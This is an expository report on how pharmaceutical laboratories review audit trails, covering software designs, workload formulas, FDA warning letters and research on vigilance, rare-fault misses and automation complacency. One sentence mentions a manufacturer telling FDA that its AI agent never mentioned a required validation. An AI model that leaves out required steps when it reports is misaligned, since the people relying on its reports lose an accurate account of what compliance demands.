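Time stamps that give only hours and minutes can hide the order of events. Technology Networks calls such stamps useless, because many things can happen within a minute. The invented trail in the first section had this fault. If an analyst recalculates twice at 14:33, only the position of the entries shows which result came first.

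Search functions vary enormously. Technology Networks compares four real designs:

- The first has one trail and no search, so the reviewer exports the entries to a spreadsheet. Anyone can alter the exported file, which creates a new data integrity problem.
- The second cannot export to a spreadsheet either. The reviewer prints the trail to a PDF and searches it for the one user role that has the right to modify data. If that role doesn't appear, the review stops there.
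- The third runs searches that the laboratory has defined in advance and stores their output with the analysis.
- The fourth colours each entry by whether data changed, a form of the automatic filtering that a later section examines.

In the second method, the reviewer checks who could have made bad changes instead of searching for the changes themselves. This depends on the laboratory having set the user roles correctly.

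Even with good search, a reviewer may have to gather the entries from many screens. Waters acknowledges in slides about its own product that the audit records are difficult to find, that the procedure is complicated even for experienced users, and that occasional users such as quality assurance staff find it harder still. Lander, who works on Empower at Waters, shows in a tip for users that they can right-click an item in most of the project's tables to see its audit records. But a reviewer using this method has to repeat it for each item, and a run of 24 injections has many.

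Waters responded with a viewer that merges six logs into one table for a selected injection. Some logs have no field for the action or the reason, so the table shows "N/A" there, which a reader could mistake for an analyst's omission. The viewer also lists replaced results only if they belong to the current result set. If the analyst processed the same signal into a different set, the reviewer has to fetch that result separately. The reviewer should be able to tell that it exists from the count of results per signal in step 3.

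Thermo Fisher, maker of the competing CDS Chromeleon, says that a change can involve several versions of a chromatogram and that users might need to reproduce it to understand it fully. Its software opens a second, read-only window for comparing versions side by side. McDowall recommends two large screens for much the same reason, one for the chromatogram and one for the entries.

Results may also pass from the CDS to a laboratory information management system, which tracks samples and results across the laboratory. McDowall warns that reviewers who check each system separately can miss problems in the transfer of data between them.

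### Counts, minutes and a formula

How many entries does one analysis produce, and how long does a person take to read them? No measured answer to either question turned up in the trade literature or the vendors' documents, though firms may well have internal figures. What exists is mostly rough description:

- McDowall writes that a networked CDS will have "thousands" of audit trail entries, without saying over what period.
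- Waters' white paper says that the sample and sample set histories could fill dozens of pages for a single run.
- Waters' *Empower will not archive more than 10,000 system audit trail records*, a support note, describes a text archive that stopped at 10,000 entries. Some users evidently had more, but these are system events, which the second-person reviewer doesn't read.
- TetraScience's *The $50M Anchor* (2026) puts one quality control site at 10,000 to 20,000 tests a year, and speaks of millions of injections and audit trail entries as organisations automate.

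TetraScience is a vendor arguing that manual review costs too much, so its figures need some caution. If "millions" meant two million entries a year at a single site, each test would have 100 to 200 entries. But the company lumps injections and entries together and seems to be describing whole organisations, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

Newton and McDowall come closest to giving a review time. They say that for methods that use several stand-alone electronic systems, second-person review can take longer than performing the method. This is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and it covers the whole review, including logbooks, so much of the time may be spent walking to shelves. The companies' working group calls audit trail review manual and "resource intensive" but doesn't say how many hours it takes.

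BioPharm International (2025) describes how Eli Lilly redesigned its audit trail review to reduce the burden, and reports more than 100 external inspections of the company's commercial manufacturing sites in the two years after Lilly published the new process. A large firm presumably wouldn't redesign its process to save a few minutes a week. The inspections test whether the process satisfies inspectors, but they don't measure how many faults reviewers notice.

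Without measurements, we can still work out how the workload grows. If *A* is the number of analyses a week, *E* the entries per analysis and *s* the seconds a person spends on each entry, then

reading time = *A* × *E* × *s*

A hypothetical laboratory that runs 200 analyses a week, each with 50 audit trail entries, has 10,000 entries a week to review. At 3 seconds an entry, reading them takes 8 hours 20 minutes, a little over one working day. At ten times the volume, it takes about 83 hours, slightly more than two people's full 40-hour weeks.

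Three seconds is enough to read a line and move on, but a real review also involves finding the trail and following up the odd entry. Let *o* be the time needed to open the records for one analysis, *q* the share of entries that need a closer look, and *c* the time each closer look takes:

review time = *A* × (*o* + *E* × (*s* + *q* × *c*))

Suppose opening a record takes two minutes, one entry in a hundred needs a closer look, and each closer look takes five minutes. The laboratory would then spend 8 hours 20 minutes a week on reading, another 8 hours 20 minutes on 100 closer looks, and 6 hours 40 minutes on opening records, for a total of 23 hours 20 minutes. At ten times the volume, the total would be about 233 hours, or full-time work for nearly six people. These inputs are guesses too, but a small share of puzzling entries can take as much time as all the reading.

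Among the design faults, scattered logs increase *o* and system messages increase *s*. Uninformative reasons increase *c* because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the analyst could have written down. Removing change permissions that analysts don't need reduces both *E* and *q*. The formula also assumes that the reader is as alert in the eighth hour as in the first, which is doubtful for reasons given in a later section.

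A firm can also reduce *A* by reviewing fewer analyses. In *Risk-based Determination of the Scope and Frequency of Audit Trail Reviews*, the same panel of experts suggests checking all batches at first and perhaps moving to a lower frequency after a long period, such as a year. They warn that inspectors may object. Another difficulty is that a year without findings could mean either that the data were sound or that the reviewers were skimming.

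A reviewer under time pressure can simply skip the closer looks. In the invented laboratory, this cuts the week's review from 23 hours 20 minutes to 15 hours, and the signatures look the same. Newton and McDowall put much of the blame on managers who complain about how long review takes and don't pay for better software. They also think firms should reward good reviewers for the errors they catch. These reviewers are often senior people, so their hours are expensive. In Newton and McDowall's account, the skipping starts when a reviewer comes to something small, like a pipette's calibration logbook, thinks "After all, how often has it failed?" and doesn't check it.

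## What do inspectors find when they check the reviews?

A signed review is weak evidence that anyone read the records carefully. The more useful findings therefore come from inspectors who went to the instruments, found something a reviewer should have questioned, and asked what the firm had done about it. FDA warning letters from 2024 to 2026 describe several ways that review failed. Missing procedures are the best documented, probably because an inspector can prove a procedure is missing by asking to see it.

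### No procedure told anyone to read

FDA inspected Ava Inc, a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois, in October 2025 and found that the company's quality unit had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails and raw instrument data before releasing batches. FDA issued a warning letter on 14 April 2026 (*Ava Inc*, 2026).

Ava's analysts regularly ran product samples as "trial" injections, a practice MHRA had warned about in 2015. In one case an analyst tested a solution for use on the skin by gas chromatography (GC), which separates vaporised ingredients in a stream of gas. The first trial result was above the permitted range. The analyst ran a second trial, then injected again from another vial position and reported that result, which was within the range. Nobody investigated the failing results, and the notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared those samples.

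Ava's system activity log recorded similar trials on the laboratory's HPLC instruments. Entries from October 2023 to October 2025 show the instrument running a sample from a particular vial position. (FDA redacted the position and the number of entries in the public copy of the letter.) Each entry looks like ordinary work, so a reviewer could recognize the trials only by knowing, as the analysts did, that the laboratory used that position for them.

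Ava blamed the operators, saying they had broken company procedure by not recording the trial injections. But its GC procedure required a trial injection before each sequence and stated that nobody should process the result as raw data. FDA asked for an independent review of every trial injection from the past five years and asked whether any affected batches were still on the market.

### Required reviews that people didn't do, or did on paper

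Some firms had a duty to check a report against its data and failed to do so properly. *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes a safety study in rats and rabbits whose final report left out the deaths of two male rats. FDA faulted the quality assurance unit for failing to review the report to make sure it reflected the raw data.

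This finding shows a problem with findings about review in general, although it doesn't concern an audit trail. FDA could have written the same sentence whether nobody compared the report with the data or somebody did and overlooked the rats. A firm that skips reviews needs better discipline or more staff, but more signatures won't help a firm whose reviewers miss things.

Ava's procedure required quality assurance staff to be independent of quality control, the department that tests the product. But FDA found that quality control had given the final quality assurance approval since at least 2023. Ava thought high staff turnover was probably the cause.

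Persōn & Covey, a Californian maker of skin and hair products, received a warning letter in September 2025. According to *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* (2025), a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, nobody at the firm reviewed raw or electronic data, or independently reviewed audit trails at any set interval. If reviewers looked at anything, it was presumably paper and finished reports, as at Able Laboratories two decades earlier.

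Opening the audit trail might not have helped much, because the laboratory software had only one type of user, "System Administrator", and people shared passwords for Windows and the instrument software. A reviewer who found a moved baseline would have had trouble finding out who moved it.

### Trails that nobody could have read properly

Sometimes there is no usable trail:

- *FDA Warning Letter*, a trade news item, describes a letter of June 2024 to a Chinese manufacturer that ran HPLC tests without audit trails and couldn't adequately explain what the tests were for.
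- *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* covers a firm that had lost or discarded GC data and held files with wrong time stamps and no audit trail. FDA asked how the firm could trace them.
- In Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025), the fault was in a clinical trial. Somebody had deleted electronic assessments of the trial's main outcomes, and the audit trails went with them.

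Ava had a subtler version of this fault. The audit trail of its infrared spectrometer, which identifies a substance by the light it absorbs, showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025. The instrument's separate usage log listed drug tests in that period, which a reviewer reading only the audit trail would have missed. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed, which may fully explain the gap.

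In a March 2026 letter to Microbiological Testing & Consulting, LLC, a contract laboratory in Illinois, FDA reported that analysts routinely left out the equipment number, the sample size, the incubation temperature and even their own names. FDA noted that people cannot reliably review incomplete records. Most of the missing details are metadata, and without them a reviewer can confirm only that someone wrote down a number.

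None of these letters describes a reviewer who lacked a login or who opened a trail and couldn't understand it. The closest example is in MHRA (2016), a post about the agency's guidance, which mentions that inspections had shown "an unexpected interpretation of the requirements" but gives no details. A manufacturer also told FDA that its AI agent had never mentioned a required validation, but that case, discussed in a later section, concerns a different duty. Reviewers who can't read their trails may still be common, but an inspector would probably have to sit beside a reviewer and watch to find one.

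### Approval in spite of the evidence

A reviewer can also notice a fault and let the product through. At Persōn & Covey, a bulk intermediate (a part-finished product) repeatedly failed its assay, the test of how much active ingredient it contains. The FDA Group reports that the firm disregarded the failures until a later sample passed, and that the quality unit didn't investigate them. The people who disregarded the failures already knew about them, so even a reviewer who caught every fault wouldn't have changed the outcome unless somebody with authority acted on the findings.

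FDA found incomplete laboratory records at Curia New York, a manufacturer in Rensselaer. Because of the gaps, the company didn't account for every result its equipment produced when it judged a batch of ingredients, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

The Ava case comes closest to showing a quality unit approving batches despite evidence of deletion. Inspectors found several deleted GC sequences in a computer's recycle bin, including some from stability tests and system suitability tests, which check that the instrument works properly. The analysts had administrator rights that allowed them to delete data. But FDA doesn't describe anyone opening a log, seeing a deletion and signing anyway. A regulator would most want to know about that failure, and it is the hardest to prove afterwards because a reviewer can always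 claim not to have noticed the deletion.

### The missing plate counts at Eurofins

In June 2026, the FDA inspected a Eurofins site in Horsham, Pennsylvania, that tests medicines and their components for microorganisms. Eurofins tests samples for other companies and has more than 950 laboratories. The inspection led to a warning letter, which BioSpace, a drug industry news site, reported in October.

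The letter centred on pour plates. An analyst mixes a sample with warm, liquid nutrient jelly, pours it into a dish and lets it set. Over the following days, microbes in the sample grow into visible colonies, which the analyst counts. Unlike HPLC, manual counting produces no stored detector signal. Until someone writes down the number, the plate is the only evidence, and laboratories eventually discard their plates.

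An FDA inspector saw a microbiologist fail to record results. Eurofins then interviewed its analysts, reviewed its past data, and told FDA that recording had been inconsistent since February 2025, about sixteen months before the inspection. Some analysts had been recording pour plate results only in certain circumstances, which BioSpace doesn't specify. Omitting empty plates would be sloppy, but contaminated medicine could reach patients if analysts omitted crowded ones.

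A count that nobody entered, like Berg's unrecorded test, would be missing from even a perfect audit trail. Comparing the number of plates poured with the number of counts entered might reveal the missing count, if somebody had recorded the pouring. Otherwise a second person has to look at the plate before it is discarded. FDA told Eurofins that its lack of secondary verification was unacceptable.

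The inspector also saw cracked, dried-out plates. FDA explained that results from such plates are invalid even when they are within specification, because the damage may have stopped microbes from growing. Eurofins investigated and concluded from interviews and a limited review of records that its results were valid. FDA rejected this because there were no photographs of the plates and Eurofins had acknowledged that the records were unreliable. Berg's invented baseline change could still be checked years later because the software had kept the signal and the old value, but nobody can recount a plate after the laboratory has thrown it away.

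Other inspectors have found similar faults by watching people work. According to RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*, an inspector at the Indian drug maker Wizcure Pharmaa saw visible growth on staff monitoring plates, and FDA cited the company for falsifying test data. *Sterility Testing, GPT and More* (GPT is a growth promotion test, which checks that microbes can grow in the culture jelly) describes a laboratory where one person counted the plates, entered the data and made the first evaluation. Nobody else looked at the plates, and FDA found wrong counts.

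### Why the published counts give no failure rate

Nobody seems to have published a count of inspectors' findings about audit trail review. The published totals cover only the broader set of findings that includes them.

Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 warning letters about drugs and biologics in FDA's 2025 fiscal year, up from 190 the year before. Of these, 135 followed an inspection. Sixteen of the 135 went to people or companies running clinical trials, and in the other 119 cases an inspector might have examined a manufacturer's laboratory. Another 143 letters came from FDA staff reading websites, labels and advertisements, so the total could have risen by 59% without laboratories getting worse. RAPS (2025) reported that 35% of the letters from FDA's drug centre that year cited GMP violations, but did not separate out audit trails.

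Even if somebody went through the 119 letters and counted, the answer wouldn't be the share of laboratories with bad reviews, because a laboratory has to pass through several filters before it appears in one:

1. FDA has to inspect it. Some inspections are routine, but others are "for cause", which means that FDA already has a reason to worry.
2. The inspector has to notice the failure. At Able, inspectors missed it several times.
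3. FDA has to escalate from a Form 483 to a warning letter. In ArentFox Schiff's *All Filler, No Foundation*, the law firm describes this happening to a company that didn't offer a convincing plan for fixing the faults. National Law Review (2026) found that in the vast majority of that year's letters from the drug centre, FDA called the firm's reply to the Form 483 inadequate. A firm with poor audit trail review and a very good reply may never get a letter.

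Form 483s would be a better sample, since they come before the third filter, but FDA publishes only some of them. Arnold & Porter explains that the agency chooses case by case, or posts a form once three or more people have requested it. FDA withholds forms while an inspection is open or while it is pursuing enforcement. Warning letters can also appear late, so a count for the most recent year will miss some. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Inside Warning Letters* (2025) found that FDA posted one letter to a device company 355 days after issuing it, and one from its drug centre after 277 days.

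A small calculation shows how much the first two filters matter. Let *f* be the share of all laboratories whose audit trail review is bad. FDA inspects a fraction *a* of those laboratories and a fraction *b* of the good ones, and its inspectors have a hit rate *h* for bad reviews. If inspectors never fault a good review, then

share of inspections with a finding = (*f* × *a* × *h*) ÷ (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*)

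If inspectors reported bad reviews at 30% of the laboratories they inspected, that figure would be compatible with very different shares of all laboratories having bad reviews, as two made-up examples show. In the first, 20% of laboratories have bad reviews, FDA inspects 30% of these and 10% of the others, and inspectors notice 70% of the bad reviews they encounter. They would then report bad reviews at 0.042 ÷ 0.14, or 30%, of the laboratories they inspect. In the second, 60% of laboratories have bad reviews, FDA picks laboratories at random, and inspectors notice half of the bad reviews, which also gives 30%.

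Even if we knew *f*, we still wouldn't know what share of faults reviewers catch, because *f* counts firms, and a firm can satisfy its inspectors while its reviewers miss most faults.

### Faults that firms caught themselves

Successful audit trail reviews are very hard to find in public documents. When a second-person reviewer spots an unjustified baseline and sends the result back, the laboratory may record the problem in its own files, but FDA has no reason to write a letter about it. Public records therefore contain mostly reviews that failed, however many succeeded, and it would be unfair to judge audit trail review by those failures alone.

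The closest case to a success was at Huons, a South Korean drug maker, where management itself told FDA about data integrity breaches. BioSpace's *Jubilant draws FDA rebuke for delayed mold investigation and quality unit lapses* reports that a microbiology team leader had ordered staff to discard plates with significant growth and to change camera time stamps so they could backdate documents. The leader also cut completed pages out of a logbook with a knife and replaced them with altered ones made to look like the originals. Huons told FDA that the people involved no longer worked there, and it suspended production for the US market.

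BioSpace doesn't report how Huons found out. A reviewer may have noticed the new pages, or an analyst who disliked being told to backdate records may have complained, as the whistle-blower did at Able. The case also weakens the idea that photographs would solve the problem at Eurofins, since somebody who can alter the camera's clock can put any date on a photograph.

In another case, mentioned by National Law Review, a feed manufacturer reported its own drug mix-up, which had killed at least 16 cattle, and FDA still sent it a warning letter. Routine review hardly played a part in uncovering the mix-up. A manager deciding whether to tell FDA about a fault that a reviewer has found might conclude from this that reporting is not worthwhile, although the manufacturer might have fared worse by hiding the mix-up.

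This report has no well-described public case of someone reading an audit trail, noticing a falsified result and stopping it before an inspector arrived. Such cases very probably exist, and the lack of published ones is weak evidence about how often review works.

### Does the expectation of a reader deter people?

Review could be worthwhile even if reviewers rarely caught anyone, because analysts who expect somebody to read the audit trail may not falsify results. FDA argued similarly in 1997 that people falsify records where detection is unlikely.

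Suppose an analyst is tempted to move a baseline. If *r* is the chance that somebody reads the entry, *h* the chance that the reader recognises the fault, and *C* the cost to the analyst of being caught, the expected cost is

*r* × *h* × *C*

Making review compulsory may raise *r* from near zero to one, but if reviewers notice only 30% of faults, the expected penalty is less than a third of what it would be with a perfect reviewer. The effect depends on what the analyst believes *r* and *h* to be. A new employee may assume the reviewer is thorough and behave accordingly. An analyst who has worked there for ten years has seen which changes come back with questions, and may know the reviewers' hit rate better than the quality unit does.

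There is little evidence for deterrence, and no study seems to have measured it in these laboratories. Ava's analysts kept making trial HPLC injections for years after the firm removed them from the HPLC procedure in 2022, while the activity log recorded them. This fits FDA's argument. But there is no comparison laboratory with the same habits where someone was actively reading the log, and Ava's GC procedure still included trial injections, so the analysts may not have thought they were doing anything wrong.

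In *FDA issues warning letters for GMP, GCP violations*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that FDA cited some companies for violations similar to those found in earlier inspections. In November 2024, FDA spoke to Jubilant HollisterStier about weak oversight of environmental controls at a Canadian plant. According to BioSpace, a worrying trend in microbial counts began the following February, and the company didn't investigate it until the end of August. Jubilant blamed former supervisors who had wrongly told staff that no investigation was needed.

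These cases count only slightly against a strong deterrent effect, because firms that improved for fear of another inspection don't get a second letter and so are missing from the evidence. Jubilant's failure was also one of judgement, and expecting the records to be read may do more to discourage lying than to correct a misunderstanding.

The Huons case suggests that review may have another effect. The team leader cut pages out of a logbook and forged replacements, which makes sense only if they expected somebody to read it. That expectation didn't stop the falsification, but it made the leader go to more trouble to hide it. The extra trouble presumably deters some people, but those who go ahead leave records that are harder to fault.

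A firm with many laboratories could test for deterrence by introducing audit trail review at some sites a few months before others. It would record each time an analyst redraws a baseline or reprocesses a failing result, before any reviewer sees the change. If these attempts fell only at the sites with review, that would be decent evidence of deterrence. Final results alone wouldn't distinguish analysts who held back from those whose changes a reviewer had reversed. The firm would also have to watch for work moving onto instruments outside the system, which would lower the count even if analysts were altering results as often as before.

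## Why do careful readers miss rare faults?

A reviewer who signs off a moved baseline may never have opened the record, or may have read every entry with reasonable care and seen nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied the second kind of miss since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, radiologists, baggage screeners, nurses and many students. None of the experiments below used an audit trail, so their relevance to audit trail review depends on how closely each task resembles it.

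### Watching for a skipped step

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiment, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the volunteers had to report each skip. The skips had a prevalence of 1% among the 1,200 movements.

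Volunteers missed more skips as the session went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Researchers have argued ever since about what causes the decline. The watcher might become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher might see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter criterion. Both lower the hit rate, so the hit rate alone can't separate them, as *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper, explains. We also need the false alarm rate, the share of sound items wrongly reported, which falls with a stricter criterion but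 not with a loss of sensitivity.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of experiments on whether people miss more signals over time because they become less able to distinguish them (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a stricter criterion). Two studies from 1963 gave opposite answers. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell, by 0.71 on average on a standardised scale. Critics replied that volunteers in many of these tests made hardly any false alarms to begin with. When false alarms are already near zero, a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate, which looks like lost sensitivity.

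The critics tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. For one group they added decoys, words for creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity hadn't changed. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 99 young adults, found evidence for a stricter criterion, lost sensitivity and lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity.

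In the clock test, the pointer's skip is over in a second, but an audit trail entry stays on the screen, and the reviewer can scroll back and set the pace. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain in view. If he was right, the clock test is a poor model of audit trail review.

An experiment published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is a closer match. Fifty-two people watched a screen of letters and numbers for two hours and reported a particular change, which occurred ten times in each half hour. They took significantly longer to notice it as the session went on. A reviewer with thirty more results waiting can't take longer over each one, so they probably skip some of the reading instead. The eighth hour of review is therefore likely to be worse than the first, though we can't estimate by how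 much from the clock test.

### If faults are rare, people miss more of them

The second line of research fits audit trails better. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These figures come from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper that lists replications with road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. Rarity raises the miss rate even when nobody is tired, because volunteers learn that the answer is nearly always "nothing there".

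Volunteers probably saw some of the rare targets they missed but pressed the wrong key out of habit. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses eye tracking to show that wrong key presses can't explain all the misses.

In one study, 32 volunteers looked for a T or an O among 24 similar letters, with each target present in 10% of the displays. In the ordinary version of the task, they found 68.0% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of them, and they looked at the remaining 14% or so but still answered that there was no target. An audit trail reviewer can fail in the same two ways, by never reaching an important entry, such as "Baseline corrected" at 14:33, or by reading it and moving on. Software that records which entries a reviewer opened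 can at best rule out the first failure.

Experts also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade press report, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same set in a batch with many cancers. One of the researchers warns in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the team chose the cases for the study, so the figures don't measure the hospital's overall performance. The researcher's rough guess is that low prevalence explains about half of the cancers missed in screening.

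In most of these experiments, "rare" means 1% or even 10%. The invented rate used earlier, one faulty result in a thousand, is well below that. Mitroff and Biggs studied such frequencies in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of searches in a game whose players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players presumably had less at stake than a quality unit does, and the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

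Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared. This is a problem for laboratories because their faults come in many kinds. Even if 1% of results had some fault, moved baselines might account for a fifth of those and altered weights for a twentieth. A reviewer could find a fault every week and still almost never see an altered weight.

Some audit trail work is much like what Becker's volunteers did, such as checking hundreds of peaks marked "BB" for the code "Bb". The rest is harder because the reviewer has to judge entries as well as find them, and an honestly redrawn baseline can look the same in the audit trail as a dishonest one. The experiments didn't test this judgment, which takes the most knowledge, so real hit rates might be lower still. But a reviewer who knows the analysts and the method may have useful suspicions that the volunteers lacked.

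Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, remedies that keep readers engaged should help more than those that change what readers expect. Attention and expectation are hard to separate in practice, since a reader who expects to find nothing has little reason to concentrate.

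### 208 queries and eight faults

Here is an invented example of how rarity teaches a reader to expect nothing. A reviewer reads 10,000 audit trail entries, of which 10 are faulty, so the prevalence is 0.1%. The reviewer notices 80% of the faults and wrongly questions 2% of the sound entries. That sounds like good work, and it produces

10 × 80% = 8 real faults

9,990 × 2% ≈ 200 false alarms

The reviewer sends analysts 208 queries, and 8 of them, or 4%, concern a real fault. With *p* for prevalence, *h* for the hit rate and *g* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

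share of queries that are real = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *g*)

When *p*, the share of entries that are faulty, is tiny, most flagged entries are false alarms because sound entries far outnumber faulty ones. Here, less than 5% of flagged entries would be real faults even if the reader caught every fault (*h* = 100%). Only lowering *g*, the share of sound entries wrongly flagged, would raise that figure much.

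If real and false queries come in random order, the chance that a reviewer's first twenty are all false alarms is about 46%. Each time, an analyst explains that there was an air bubble. If a query takes five minutes to settle, as in the earlier workload estimate, the reviewer spends 16 hours 40 minutes on sound entries and 40 minutes on faulty ones. The reviewer gets an answer to every false alarm but never hears about the two missed faults, so almost all the feedback is a reason to raise fewer queries.

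A sensible person responds by asking less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from criterion, lets us work out the price. The theory assumes that each entry gives the reader some degree of suspicion, that suspicion follows one bell curve for sound entries and another, further up the scale, for faulty ones, and that the reader queries everything above a chosen point. If the curves have the same width, sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

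*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*g*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For our reviewer, *d*′ = 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. The three readers in the table all have that sensitivity and differ only in how much suspicion they need before they ask.

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Queries | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks readily | 80% | 2% | 208 | 8 | 2 |
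| Asks less | 50% | 0.2% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks rarely | 37% | 0.06% | 10 | about 4 | about 6 |

The third reader looks best to everyone in the laboratory because analysts get ten queries instead of 208, roughly four in ten of them are justified, and batches go out on time. The first reader looks like a nuisance, and only someone who knew the true number of faults could see that this reader caught twice as many.

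Klein and Feltmate describe evidence that people drift towards the third row. Experimenters call this probability matching, because observers adjust how often they report a signal to match how often they think signals occur. Observers usually overestimate at first, then report fewer signals as they learn. A reanalysis of 30 published studies found that this was a major contributor to the decline in detections over time. An industrial inspection study found the same pattern, so it isn't confined to experiments with clocks and flashes.

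Reviewers who come to raise fewer queries aren't necessarily being irrational. If a query took an hour of a chemist's time and a missed fault did very little harm, asking rarely would be the right policy. But in a laboratory that tests medicines, a missed fault can put a bad batch on sale, which harms patients, not the reviewer who avoided an argument by not asking. A firm should therefore decide how many false alarms it will accept, instead of leaving each reviewer to infer the limit from colleagues' irritation.

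### A second person checks the medicine

Double-checking medicines in hospitals resembles second-person review more closely than any laboratory search task does. Before giving a high-risk medicine, two nurses verify the patient's and the medicine's details and document that they did.

The evidence that double-checking works is thin. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than a single check. Most of the studies in that review didn't define independent double-checking or establish whether nurses did it, so a lack of benefit could mean either that the check doesn't work or that nurses didn't perform it.

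*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer before hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says "five milligrams, yes?" and the second agrees, which produces the same paperwork. The review also lists barriers to double-checking that laboratory staff will recognize, including interruptions, high workload, the lack of a second person, and a belief that the check isn't really necessary.

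In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 hospital simulation, researchers set up a drug administration scene containing eight errors and hazards. Participants identified or avoided a median of six. Only 55% noticed the documented allergies, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the one in the electronic record. Participants did much worse at double-checking than at their own work, completing a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 48% checked the dosage, which was the most commonly completed item.

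Audit trail review tends to prime the reviewer, who sees the reported 95.3% and the analyst's entry "Baseline corrected" before opening the signal. The reviewer then has to decide whether to disagree with a colleague. A laboratory could make the check more independent by first showing the reviewer the raw signal, without the analyst's baseline or result, and asking where the baseline should go. That would take too long for every peak, but it might be practical for peaks with hand-drawn baselines.

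Independence also determines how much a second reader adds. If the first reader finds a share *h*₁ of the faults and the second finds *h*₂ of whatever is left, the share that both miss is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂)

Two readers who each catch 50% of faults would together catch 75% if the second were as likely to catch the faults the first missed as any others. But those faults are harder to see, and two people trained by the same supervisor probably overlook the same things, so the real figure would be between 50% and 75%. Becker and colleagues report that experiments have given mixed results on whether double reading reduces the extra misses that rarity causes.

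### When software has already looked

Reviewers increasingly read records that software has already processed, flagged or coloured. As a result, they check the software less often than they should and miss its failures, which psychologists call complacency. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other manual tasks compete for a person's attention. Second-person reviewers are often in this position because they have tests of their own to run.

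Complacency affects experts as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that developed a scale for measuring it. The paper describes an experiment in which people caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even with less reliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) adds that supervisors of automation can have trouble understanding a failure because they were not following the work when it happened.

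Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate two ways an aid can fail after a run of correct performance: it can give wrong advice, or give none when it should have. In a laboratory, wrong advice would be a flag on a sound entry, which wastes five minutes. Missing advice would be the lack of a flag on an altered weight, which leaves the reviewer no particular reason to look there. A column that shows "manual: no" for every injection in a run makes it easy for the reviewer to skip the chromatograms, which is presumably why McDowall insists on looking at them all.

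These experiments resemble audit trail review only when software is part of the review. For a reviewer who scrolls through a raw log, the rarity of faults is the bigger worry.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The obvious remedy is to make people look harder or longer, and it has mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several attempts to reduce the extra misses that rarity causes:

- An eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet. They didn't search more thoroughly, and the effect stayed the same size.
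- A forced delay before answering didn't remove the effect.
- Splitting the display into two halves, shown one after the other, didn't reduce it.
- Video recording improved detection overall, but rare targets remained at the same disadvantage.

Some chromatography software keeps the sign-off button disabled until every page has appeared on screen. This forces a delay, but the evidence suggests it wouldn't make a reviewer much better at noticing a rare fault.

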